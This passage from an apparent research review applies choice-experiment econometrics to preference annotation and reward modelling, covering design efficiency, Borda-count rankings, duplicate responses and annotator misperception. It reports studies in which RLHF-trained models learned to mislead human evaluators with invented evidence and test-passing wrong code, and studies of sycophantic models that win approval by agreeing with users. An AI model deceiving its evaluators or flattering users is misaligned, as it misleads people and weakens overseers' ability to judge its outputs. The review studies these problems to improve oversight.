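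None of these methods can fully isolate the effect of refusal. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query, ranging from direct refusal to full compliance. This keeps the query fixed, but a full answer contains more information than a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of refusals, reviews evidence that people think worse of a bare refusal than of a reply that gives safe general information and withholds the harmful details. They may dislike being refused, or they may want the information. No edit can separate the two completely, because a reply that includes everything the user asked for is not a refusal. A researcher can keep the information constant and vary only how the refusal is expressed, for example by including or omitting reasons. That measures how people prefer to be refused, which is useful for writing refusals, but it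 does not show how much they would give up to get an answer.

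## Who decides which alternatives are compared

An annotator can only choose between the responses shown. In a designed choice experiment, the researcher decides which options appear together, and statisticians have worked out in detail how to do this well. In preference annotation, usually nobody chooses the comparisons for how informative they are.

### How researchers build choice sets

A researcher first decides which levels each attribute can take. In the survey behind the tutorial *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, two attributes had four levels and the other three had three each, which gives $4^2 \times 3^3 = 432$ possible options and far more possible pairs. The survey used 96 of these options, arranged in 48 pairs. A traditional way to pick such a subset is an orthogonal design, in which the attributes are uncorrelated and each level appears equally often.

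Efficient designs aim directly at precise estimates. Let $d_s$ list the attribute differences between the two options in pair $s$, and let $p_s$ be the logit probability of choosing the first. The information matrix is

$$M = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s' .$$

*Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (Mao and Kessels, 2026) gives the general formula for larger choice sets. In a large survey, the inverse of $M$ approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated coefficients. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of $M$, and a D-efficient design comes close. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of choice experiments on medical AI, includes 25 experiments with a reported design. Thirteen used a design of this kind, and seven used an orthogonal or similar design.

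Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people value a cited source and how much they mind an extra 100 words. In all 100 pairs, one answer cites a source and is also 100 words longer, so $d_s = (1, 1)$ every time. The probability of choosing that answer is $\sigma(\beta_1 + \beta_2)$. If 60% of people choose it, the coefficients add up to about 0.4, but they might be 1 and −0.6 (people like sources and dislike length) or −0.6 and 1 (the reverse). With choices close to even, the information matrix is roughly

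$$M = 25\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has a determinant of zero and no inverse. Another million pairs of the same kind would not help.

If the answer with the source is instead 100 words shorter in ten of the pairs, the off-diagonal entries of $M$ fall from 25 to 20, $M$ becomes invertible, and each coefficient has a standard error of 0.33. With a 50–50 mix, the off-diagonal entries are zero and the standard error is 0.20. The researcher would need 278 pairs in the 90–10 mix to match the precision of 100 pairs in the 50–50 mix.

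The factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ is 0.25 when two options are equally attractive and 0.0475 when 95% of people pick the same one, so an obvious choice contributes less than a fifth as much information. But $p_s$ depends on the coefficients the survey is meant to estimate. Designers can set them all to zero, guess specific values, or average over a range of plausible values, which is the Bayesian approach that Mao and Kessels prefer. According to *Discrete choice experiments* (Alamri, Georgiou and Stylianou, 2023), orthogonal designs are D-optimal only if the coefficients are zero and all options are equally likely to be chosen.

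A design also depends on the model the researcher expects to fit. In one healthcare survey that Mao and Kessels revisit, the researchers planned for 12 interaction parameters, which let the value of a treatment type depend on the other attributes. Only the interactions between treatment type and disease severity and between treatment type and patient age were significant. Mao and Kessels therefore build designs that perform well both with and without interactions.

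### How annotation pairs arise

Annotation data are seldom planned this way. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) points out that Anthropic's crowdworkers could write to the model about anything they liked. The answers to a prompt may also closely resemble one another, depending on how the model was trained. If a model tends to add sources and length at the same time, its responses will resemble the 90–10 mix or something worse.

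Comparisons are also extremely sparse. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with a public leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or more than 26,000 per model on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response is compared with one other response, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate utility for each response, so the reward model has to rely on features that responses share.

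Random pairs also tend to be close in quality. When Sun and colleagues scored ten responses per prompt with a reward model, the average gap between two random responses was similar to the gap between the two middle-ranked responses. Pairs of similar quality have a high $p_s(1-p_s)$, but if the texts barely differ in their features, $d_s$ is small and the label still carries little information.

### When the selection affects only precision

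In the example with sources and length, the 90–10 mix gives noisier estimates of the same two coefficients than the balanced mix does. More generally, the choice of comparisons affects the precision of the estimates but not the quantity estimated, provided the comparisons can separate the attributes. This assumes that the model is correctly specified and that everyone shares the same tastes.

With unlimited data, a logit's likelihood for each pair is highest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If these premises hold, one set of coefficients achieves this for every pair, so it remains the best fit however often each pair appears. If no single set of coefficients can match all the pairs, the fit is a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. The estimate then depends on the selection of pairs, even with unlimited data.

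Different tastes are enough to cause this. If two groups each follow a logit, their pooled choices generally do not, and annotators' tastes differ, for example about bulleted lists. Even people with identical tastes can produce mixed data if they have different instructions. Anthropic asked for the more helpful response in one part of its dataset and the less harmful one in another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the instruction as "hidden context", which affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input.

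### What a pooled reward ranks

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the compromise is for uniformly sampled pairs. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to any sampling distribution. Fix a prompt, and draw both responses in each pair independently from a distribution $D$. Let $q(y,y')$ be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. The expected loss is

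$$-\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\Big[q(y,y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\big(1-q(y,y')\big)\log\sigma\big(r(y')-r(y)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the model is flexible enough to give each response any score. Differentiating with respect to $r(y)$ and setting the result to zero gives, for every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[q(y,y')\big].$$

The right-hand side is the chance that $y$ beats a randomly drawn alternative. Social choice theorists call this the (normalized) Borda count, after a voting rule that scores candidates by how many rivals they beat on each ballot. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

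If all annotators share one logit utility, that utility solves the equation for any $D$, which matches the econometric lesson, but the solution depends on $D$ when tastes differ. The result also applies to DPO, with the policy's log-probability ratio in place of the reward. However, it describes an ideal case. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalize across prompts, which obscures the rule they follow.

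Designed experiments also have this dependence. Political scientists often report an average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the change in an option's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes and the competing options. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, show that the effect depends critically on the distribution used for that averaging. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) warns that the effect can even have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. But the researcher in a designed experiment chose the distribution and can report it.

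### How much the sampling can matter

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally large groups of users:

| Reward | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

$y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally common in the data. The pooled reward ranks $y_2$ first when $y_3$ makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks $y_1$ first when $y_3$ makes up 4%, although nobody's tastes have changed.

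The pairwise probabilities explain the reversal. In a direct comparison, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 50.2% of the time. But $y_1$ beats $y_3$ 57.5% of the time and $y_2$ beats it only 52.0% of the time, so each comparison with $y_3$ favors $y_1$. Once the share of $y_3$ passes about 3.7%, $y_1$ overtakes $y_2$, however the rest is divided between the two. This happens even though $y_2$ has the highest average reward and beats each rival head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select such an option as a known failure of the Borda rule.

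The reversal in the 2%-to-4% case depends on a near tie. At a 4% share, the Borda counts are 50.20% for $y_1$ and 50.18% for $y_2$, a difference too small to detect in any real dataset. The sampling can still matter a good deal. With equal shares for all three responses, the gap grows to 52.4% against 50.7%. Shirali and colleagues also describe a version in which $y_3$ is worth 2 to both groups, where $y_1$ leads by 62% to 55%.

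Their example about summaries has three equally large groups. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The average reward is 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones, but with uniform sampling the medium summary has the highest Borda count, again by a small margin (50.2% against 49.9%). A utility gap of 1 gives a choice probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so tripling the gap only about doubles the distance from an even split. Two mild preferences for medium over short therefore slightly outweigh one strong preference for short.

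Shirali and colleagues used real data from a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and everyone else (7%), and used the logit formula to infer each group's reward for each answer. With uniform sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. "Not at all likely", the top answer among Republicans, had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others also changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

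They then repeated the analysis for 1,519 Pew questions. A different sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking in 306 of them and the top answer in 136. For half of those 306, moving 23% of the probability was enough to change the ranking. On most questions, though, the Borda ranking agreed with the average reward, probably because the parties gave similar answers.

I would not read these frequencies as estimates for chatbot data. Survey respondents who answered "Not at all likely" were describing themselves, not comparing answers as products to choose. The analysis also assumes that everyone in a party group has the same rewards, which hides disagreement within the group. A simulation by Shirali and colleagues comes closer because it uses chatbot responses. They relabelled Anthropic's data as if three groups preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A conventional reward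 model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward.

### Comparisons across prompts

Same-prompt comparisons leave an arbitrary constant for each prompt. The constant's entry in $d_s$ is zero for every such pair, so its row in the information matrix is all zeros, no matter how many of these comparisons are added. Comparing answers to different prompts can make that row nonzero, and linking $n$ prompts takes at least $n-1$ such comparisons.

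Sun and colleagues recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: they may produce more accurate labels. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes when the gap in quality is small. In their model with normally distributed utilities, an annotator of a given ability labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. The same annotator would label 77.8% of cross-prompt pairs correctly if the variance in average answer quality across prompts were three times the variance within a prompt.

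In experiments with 40,000 labels per reward model, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons. The gain was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. When the researchers instead paired the best of ten responses with the worst, the advantage mostly disappeared.

These experiments used another reward model to simulate the annotators, which is a serious limitation here. A reward model scores every text, so it can compare a sonnet with tax advice. If its developers trained it on same-prompt pairs, as is usual, those scores include the arbitrary constants. A person making such a comparison needs to know what "better" means. The instructions could ask which answer serves its own user better, but some annotators will probably still favour the answer to the more interesting or sympathetic question.

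Such reactions do not directly harm policy training, because prompt-specific constants cancel there, but they use up labels that could have taught the model about differences between responses. Cross-prompt comparisons also would not make different people's scores comparable. Shirali and colleagues note that the undetermined constant can depend on the type of user as well as the prompt, and a comparison by one person connects only that person's own constants. Cross-prompt labels are therefore optional for ranking answers to a single question, but comparing scores across questions requires either a fixed fallback option or cross-prompt labels from people.

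### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often repeat an answer in slightly different words. When annotators' tastes differ, these copies change the result, whereas if all annotators shared one utility and the preference model were correct, they would only waste some labels. In the three-response example, adding an equally common paraphrase of $y_3$ roughly doubles that answer's share, from 2% to 4%, which is enough to put $y_1$ first.

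Social choice theorists call a voting rule independent of clones if copies of a candidate do not affect its result. The Borda count lacks this property. Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to texts, calling two responses approximate clones if they are close by some measure, such as embedding distance, and all annotators value them about equally. They weight the likelihood so that responses with many close neighbours count less and unusual ones count more. Two paraphrases of $y_3$ would then together count for about as much as the original did alone.

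They prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones and that the standard one is not. They tested both on model-generated answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Adding clones changed the reward learned by the standard method significantly more than the reward learned by the weighted one.

The proof assumes that similar texts have similar values. This works when an edit replaces an adjective with a synonym, but works badly when two answers about a drug differ only in the dose, or two answers about a president only in the name. Their embeddings may be almost identical, so the method would treat them as near copies even though one answer is right and the other wrong. The analysis also assumes that the data contain every pair of responses at least once, but the data that Sun and colleagues describe are much sparser.

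### Rankings of more than two responses

Researchers can also collect more comparisons from each prompt by showing annotators more responses at once, as InstructGPT's developers did. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs and requires reading nine texts, whereas comparing the 36 pairs separately would require reading 72.

These 36 pairs are not independent, because someone who ranks the first text above the second and the second above the third has also ranked the first above the third. Nine texts have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking can convey at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent yes-or-no labels could. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, so they kept all pairs from a prompt together during training.

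Larger sets can also demand too much of respondents, so Alamri and colleagues report advice to use fewer than five alternatives in a choice experiment. That advice concerns alternatives described by short lists of attributes, and nine full language-model responses are much harder to compare.

Ranking more responses at a time does not by itself avoid the Borda result. If the responses in a set are independent draws from $D$ and the developer uses all the pairs, each pair is still two independent draws from $D$, so the pooled reward still ranks responses by their chance of beating a random alternative from $D$.

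Using only some of the pairs can change the reward even when everyone agrees. Developers sometimes sample $N$ responses, record the best as chosen, and pair it with a random one or the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) works out what the usual loss then learns. In the simplest case, where the rejected response is a separate draw from the language model, the learned reward is

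$$r(y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y)}{P(y)} .$$

This ranks the responses correctly, but the size of the gaps between their rewards depends on $N$. With a very large number of possible responses and no ties, a response that is better than a share $F$ of the model's output gets a reward of $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant. The reward gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 1.8 when $N=4$ and 4.1 when $N=8$. A policy trained with the same penalty weight $\lambda$ would move much further towards the better response when $N=8$, only because the developer drew more samples.

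### Weighting and redesigning the sampling

A developer can reply that all this is fixable, since the developer controls the sampling or at least knows it. There is something to this. Suppose the developer wants the reward to rank responses by their chance of beating a draw from a target distribution $T$, for example one in which the main kinds of answer are equally common. Multiplying the loss for each pair by

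$$\frac{T(y)\,T(y')}{D(y)\,D(y')}$$

replaces $D$ with $T$ in the Borda result. A language model assigns a probability to every text it generates, so a developer who sampled the responses can compute $D$ exactly.

The weights can be extreme. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the ratio $T/D$ for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If $T$ makes each token 5% more likely than $D$ does, the ratio for a 200-token answer is about 17,000, and a few pairs would dominate the estimate. Grouping responses into a few kinds and weighting the groups is more stable, but someone has to define the groups. Weighting also cannot add comparisons with answers the model never generated. No choice of $T$ turns the Borda ranking into a ranking by average reward in general, because anonymous choices do not determine the average.

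The alternative is to choose better pairs before anyone labels them. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal design to reward modelling by selecting pairs according to the determinant of the information matrix for the network's last layer. This favours pairs whose responses have different features and no obvious winner. *PILAF* (2025) changes how the language model samples responses. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models and simulated feedback, it needed fewer labels for the same performance. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that a scheme based on voting rules gives more stable rewards than random pairs, at least when labels are almost unlimited.

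Such methods select pairs to make estimates more precise, as survey designers do, and so they also assume a shared taste. If tastes differ, selecting informative pairs changes $D$ and therefore the ranking that the pooled reward converges to. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers a hint that this matters, though from control tasks rather than text. Active selection usually matched or beat random selection when a program with a single reward function supplied the labels. When a crowd of people supplied them, it never did better than random, possibly because the crowd's preferences were mixed. But all the methods fitted those labels poorly, so the test provides little evidence about the cause. It is also unclear how much a more precise reward model improves the final language model, a question that *Towards Optimality in Active Preference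 Learning* (2026) leaves open.

Choosing $T$ is the hardest part, because the deployed model's responses seem a natural choice and training changes them. In the three-response example with equal shares, the pooled reward ranks $y_1$ first and $y_3$ last, so training makes $y_3$ rarer. Once its share drops below 3.7%, new comparisons of responses sampled from the trained model would rank $y_2$ first.

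## Judging quality that the annotator cannot check

The suppliers in the electricity survey exist only on the cards, so if a card lists a three-year contract, the respondent can take that as true. A chatbot's answer about ibuprofen and blood pressure, however, is correct or incorrect regardless of what its readers think, and an annotator who prefers correct answers has to infer which it is.

Actual quality is whether a response has the property people want, such as correctness. Perceived quality is the annotator's belief about whether the response has that property, for example that the answer is 80% likely to be correct. A cue is a visible feature of the response that affects this belief, such as a confident tone or a list of sources.

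Economists similarly classify goods by how easily buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can inspect a search good, such as a shirt, before paying. They learn the quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by consuming it. With a credence good, such as many car repairs, they may never find out. A chatbot's response can have properties of each kind. Anyone can see its length, and a programmer can run its code to see whether it works, but a user whose headache goes away after taking the ibuprofen it recommended still doesn't know whether the drug was safe for them. A choice experiment turns every attribute into a search attribute by printing it on the card, even one that real customers would have to take on trust.

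### A belief multiplied by a value

Suppose an annotator values a correct answer 3 units of utility more than an incorrect one but cannot check either. They notice only whether an answer sounds confident. They believe that confident answers are correct with probability $q_1 = 0.8$ and other answers with probability $q_0 = 0.5$. If $v$ is the value of correctness, a confident tone raises expected utility by

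$$w = v\,(q_1 - q_0) = 3 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.9 .$$

When two answers are otherwise equal, the annotator picks the confident one with probability $\sigma(0.9)$, or 71%. A logit fitted to these choices gives confident tone a weight of 0.9, although the annotator does not care about tone.

If the annotator's beliefs are accurate, choosing by tone is sensible and finds correct answers more often than guessing does. It does harm when the confident answer is wrong and the other is right, which happens in 10% of pairs if the two answers are right or wrong independently. In those pairs, the annotator still picks the confident answer 71% of the time, while someone with the same values who could see which answer was correct would pick it 5% of the time.

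The weight on tone also depends on how the answers were generated. Even if the annotator's values stayed the same, the weight would fall to zero if confident answers became correct only half the time and the annotator knew this. At 40%, it would be −0.3. A reward model trained on the old labels would still add 0.9 for confidence. Training a policy against that reward can itself make confident answers less reliable, because the policy receives the 0.9 for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

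Preference labels alone cannot separate the belief from the value. A value of 9 and a believed difference of 0.1 also give a weight of 0.9, and an annotator who simply likes confident prose could have the same weight. Researchers who study public votes on chatbots face the same ambiguity. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of about 137,000 votes from a French government-backed website, notes that an earlier adjustment of LMArena's ranking for length and formatting could not show whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

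A cue's actual reliability is easier to measure, using answers already known to be right or wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. An annotator who knew these rates and valued correctness at 3 would give the absence of a hedge a weight of 0.71 and prefer the unhedged answer 67% of the time. But about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so this annotator would still miss most errors. The rates also pool many questions. If models hedge mainly on hard questions, a hedge is weaker evidence of which of two answers to the same question is right.

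Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how well an AI model's hedges matched its errors. Their 210 participants read recordings of the model placing puzzle pieces on someone's instructions. Participants who saw only the model's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements and could not tell wrong placements from correct ones. Another group read a precise description of each piece, plus a hedge that the researchers had attached only to wrong placements. This group accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones. For another group, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors. These participants still deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions. They had little opportunity to learn that the hedges were unreliable, and annotators who never find out which answers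 were correct have similarly little opportunity.

### Which cues people follow

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rate. The crowdworkers marked too few errors, especially in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer errors than answers written without special instructions, apparently because they were shorter and asserted less. The crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more errors, so they had the direction of the relationship between caution and errors wrong, at least for these texts.

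In *But it sounded confident*, a more recent study of medical advice, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about common complaints. Trust was two points lower on a seven-point scale when the advice was inaccurate, but differed little between confident and tentative answers. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased its answer, so they may not have noticed the change in tone. The researchers also did not vary tone and accuracy independently. People judged some topics better than others, with 11% considering an inaccurate answer about heartburn accurate, compared with 36% for one about headache with visual disturbance.

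Citations are a cue that readers can check with some effort. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from language models with web search. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a logit model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant citations apparently won votes about as well as supporting ones did.

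Researchers comparing answers to scientific questions behaved differently. *SciArena* (2025) reports that they favoured supporting citations and penalized irrelevant or contradictory ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) later analysed 12,249 of these comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Expertise may not explain the whole contrast, because the questions and models also differed, as they did between HH-RLHF and LMArena, where people reacted to refusals in opposite ways.

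Agreement with the reader can also be a cue to quality. Readers who believe their opinion is right have reason to think that an answer agreeing with it is right. They may also simply enjoy agreement, in which case the weight they give it reflects a taste. There is evidence for both. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the responses of a sycophantic model, which affirmed their views, about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic model, and had more confidence in the sycophantic model's reliability. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave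 the most useful advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions about how far to agree with users. When a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer on a test of truthfulness, accuracy was 81.9% under instructions to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% under instructions to agree. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants rated the accuracy-first version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They were discussing contested policies or drafting emails, which gave them little chance to notice its greater accuracy. Instructions to flatter did not raise ratings above those of the model with no special instructions, so there seems to be a limit to how much agreement people like. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that perceived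 quality rose from critical to neutral or affirming responses and fell again at the two most sycophantic levels.

### Experts and other raters

Hiring experts helps when they can recognize errors that other people miss. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that lay readers rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. In emotional support, annotators may miss how a response treats the user's account of a conflict. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 respond to Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist or without a role. The friend version agreed more with users' interpretations of events and their moral judgments of other people. Yet 94 lay raters found the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two clinically trained raters both detected such agreement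 in 30 cases, and a majority of lay raters detected it in only 18 of them.

The trained raters also often disagreed about this property, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their joint verdict is a better guide than the lay majority's, but it still contains error. Crowdworkers can also make more basic mistakes about tone. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), in 48% of conversations where experts considered a response dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding.

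Evaluators who agree about which answer is better may still disagree about the facts. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared physicians' and a chatbot's answers to questions about drug treatment. All three preferred the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases, and their preferences had a reliability of 0.943 (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement). Their judgments of whether an answer contained factual errors had a reliability of only 0.486. The advanced evaluator found errors in 33% of the chatbot's answers and the expert in 56%. A developer who saw only the preference labels would not see this disagreement.

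### When training changes the answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on feedback can affect people's ability to evaluate its outputs, using two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups evaluated outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which.

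| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Mistaken evaluations, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes on chatbots | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, human judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests of each program | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

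Approval rose, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness does not explain the result. When the trained reading model was wrong, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, so passing was a fairly good sign of correctness. Evaluators kept relying on that sign after training had made it less reliable.

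The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems, and the rates would probably be different today. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these misled evaluators far less often when wrong. The problem therefore came largely from a reward based on what evaluators could see. Collecting fresh labels would not fully solve this, because the new labels would come from people whom the trained model is better at misleading.

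### Fact-checking tools and AI assistance

A developer can help annotators check whether answers are correct. In the cue model, a partial check reduces the weight on tone but does not remove it. Suppose a check catches 60% of incorrect answers and never flags a correct one. Among answers that pass, confident ones are correct with probability $0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4) = 0.91$ and others with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 0.71$. The weight on tone falls from 0.9 to 0.58.

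How much an AI assistant helps people depends on what it shows them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from responses by the company's Gemini models. Crowdworkers working alone judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the human raters' majority verdict was correct 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker.

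The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of raters. Search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Compared with unassisted raters, those who saw this evidence did better when the fact-checker's verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, but significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, because they relied too much on the verdict. Accuracy on the full set reached 91.3% when the researchers used the fact-checker's verdicts where its confidence was high and the majority view of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere.

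The benefit of assistance did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. On the hard sentences, showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced accuracy. A developer would therefore have to keep testing an assistant as annotators gain experience.

Attitudes and expertise also affect how people use AI assistance. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected AI suggestions in tables of emissions data. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its mistakes. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider their judgments of long answers when an AI judge disagreed. Those with expertise only in a related field deferred to the AI significantly more often than specialists, who tended to regard the differences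 as subjective.

AI annotators can also use checking tools. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, inserted factual errors into one of two long answers. Human annotators who expressed a preference chose the answer without inserted errors 76.8% of the time. A GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt did so 63% of the time without a web-search tool and 81% with one. With a more detailed prompt, it did so 78% of the time without the tool and 80% with it. Testing a tool only on a poorly prompted judge can therefore exaggerate how much it would help a better-prompted one.

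### Misperception in choice experiments

Choice modellers could reply that survey respondents are not ideal observers either. Respondents ignore some attributes, which economists call attribute non-attendance. They doubt scenarios, such as an unfamiliar electricity company holding its price for the whole contract. They also infer things the card leaves out, as the readers of the story about nuclear weapons did. Electricity customers may prefer their local utility partly because they value reliability and believe it is more reliable. The 2.4 cents they would pay to stay could shrink if they learned that the newcomer was just as reliable.

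This reply is right that the cue model applies to choice experiments too. Non-attendance also has a close counterpart in annotation. Suppose everyone values correctness at 3, but half of the annotators do not check it. If two answers differ only in correctness and offer no cue, the correct one wins

$$0.5 \times \sigma(3) + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 73\%$$

of the time, and an ordinary logit reports a weight of about 1. This could be why factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did in the study by Hosking and colleagues. Refusals are easy to see.

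Econometricians can allow for non-attendance with a latent class model in which some classes have a coefficient of zero on an attribute. In a choice experiment, that attribute is still known, and the researcher can make it more prominent or ask respondents whether they used it. If respondents seem to be inferring reliability, the researcher can add it to the card and vary it separately. But a developer cannot label a response "correct" without first finding out whether it is. An annotator who doesn't check correctness may also give more weight to tone, which would distort the estimate for tone too. Choice econometrics can still help, but with methods that measure perceptions.

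### Measuring what annotators believe

Hybrid choice models combine people's choices with other answers from the same people. A transport survey, for example, might ask travellers to rate how comfortable a train seems and to choose between train and car. The model treats perceived comfort as an unobserved variable that influences both the rating and the choice.

For annotation, let $a_j$ be 1 if response $j$ is actually correct and 0 otherwise, and let $c_j$ be 1 if it sounds confident. A simple hybrid model for annotator $n$ has three equations:

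$$q_{nj} = q_0 + \kappa\, a_j + \gamma\, c_j + \omega_{nj},$$

$$m_{nj} = q_{nj} + \nu_{nj},$$

$$U_{nj} = v\, q_{nj} + \tau\, c_j + \varepsilon_{nj}.$$

In the top equation, which describes perceived quality, $\kappa$ measures how well annotators detect correctness and $\gamma$ measures how much a confident tone raises their belief that the response is correct. In the middle equation, $m_{nj}$ is the annotator's stated probability that the response is correct, which measures that belief with some error. In the bottom equation, which describes the choice, $\tau$ is any liking for a confident tone in itself. The random terms $\omega$ and $\nu$ cover other influences on beliefs and ratings. An analyst would normally estimate all three equations together.

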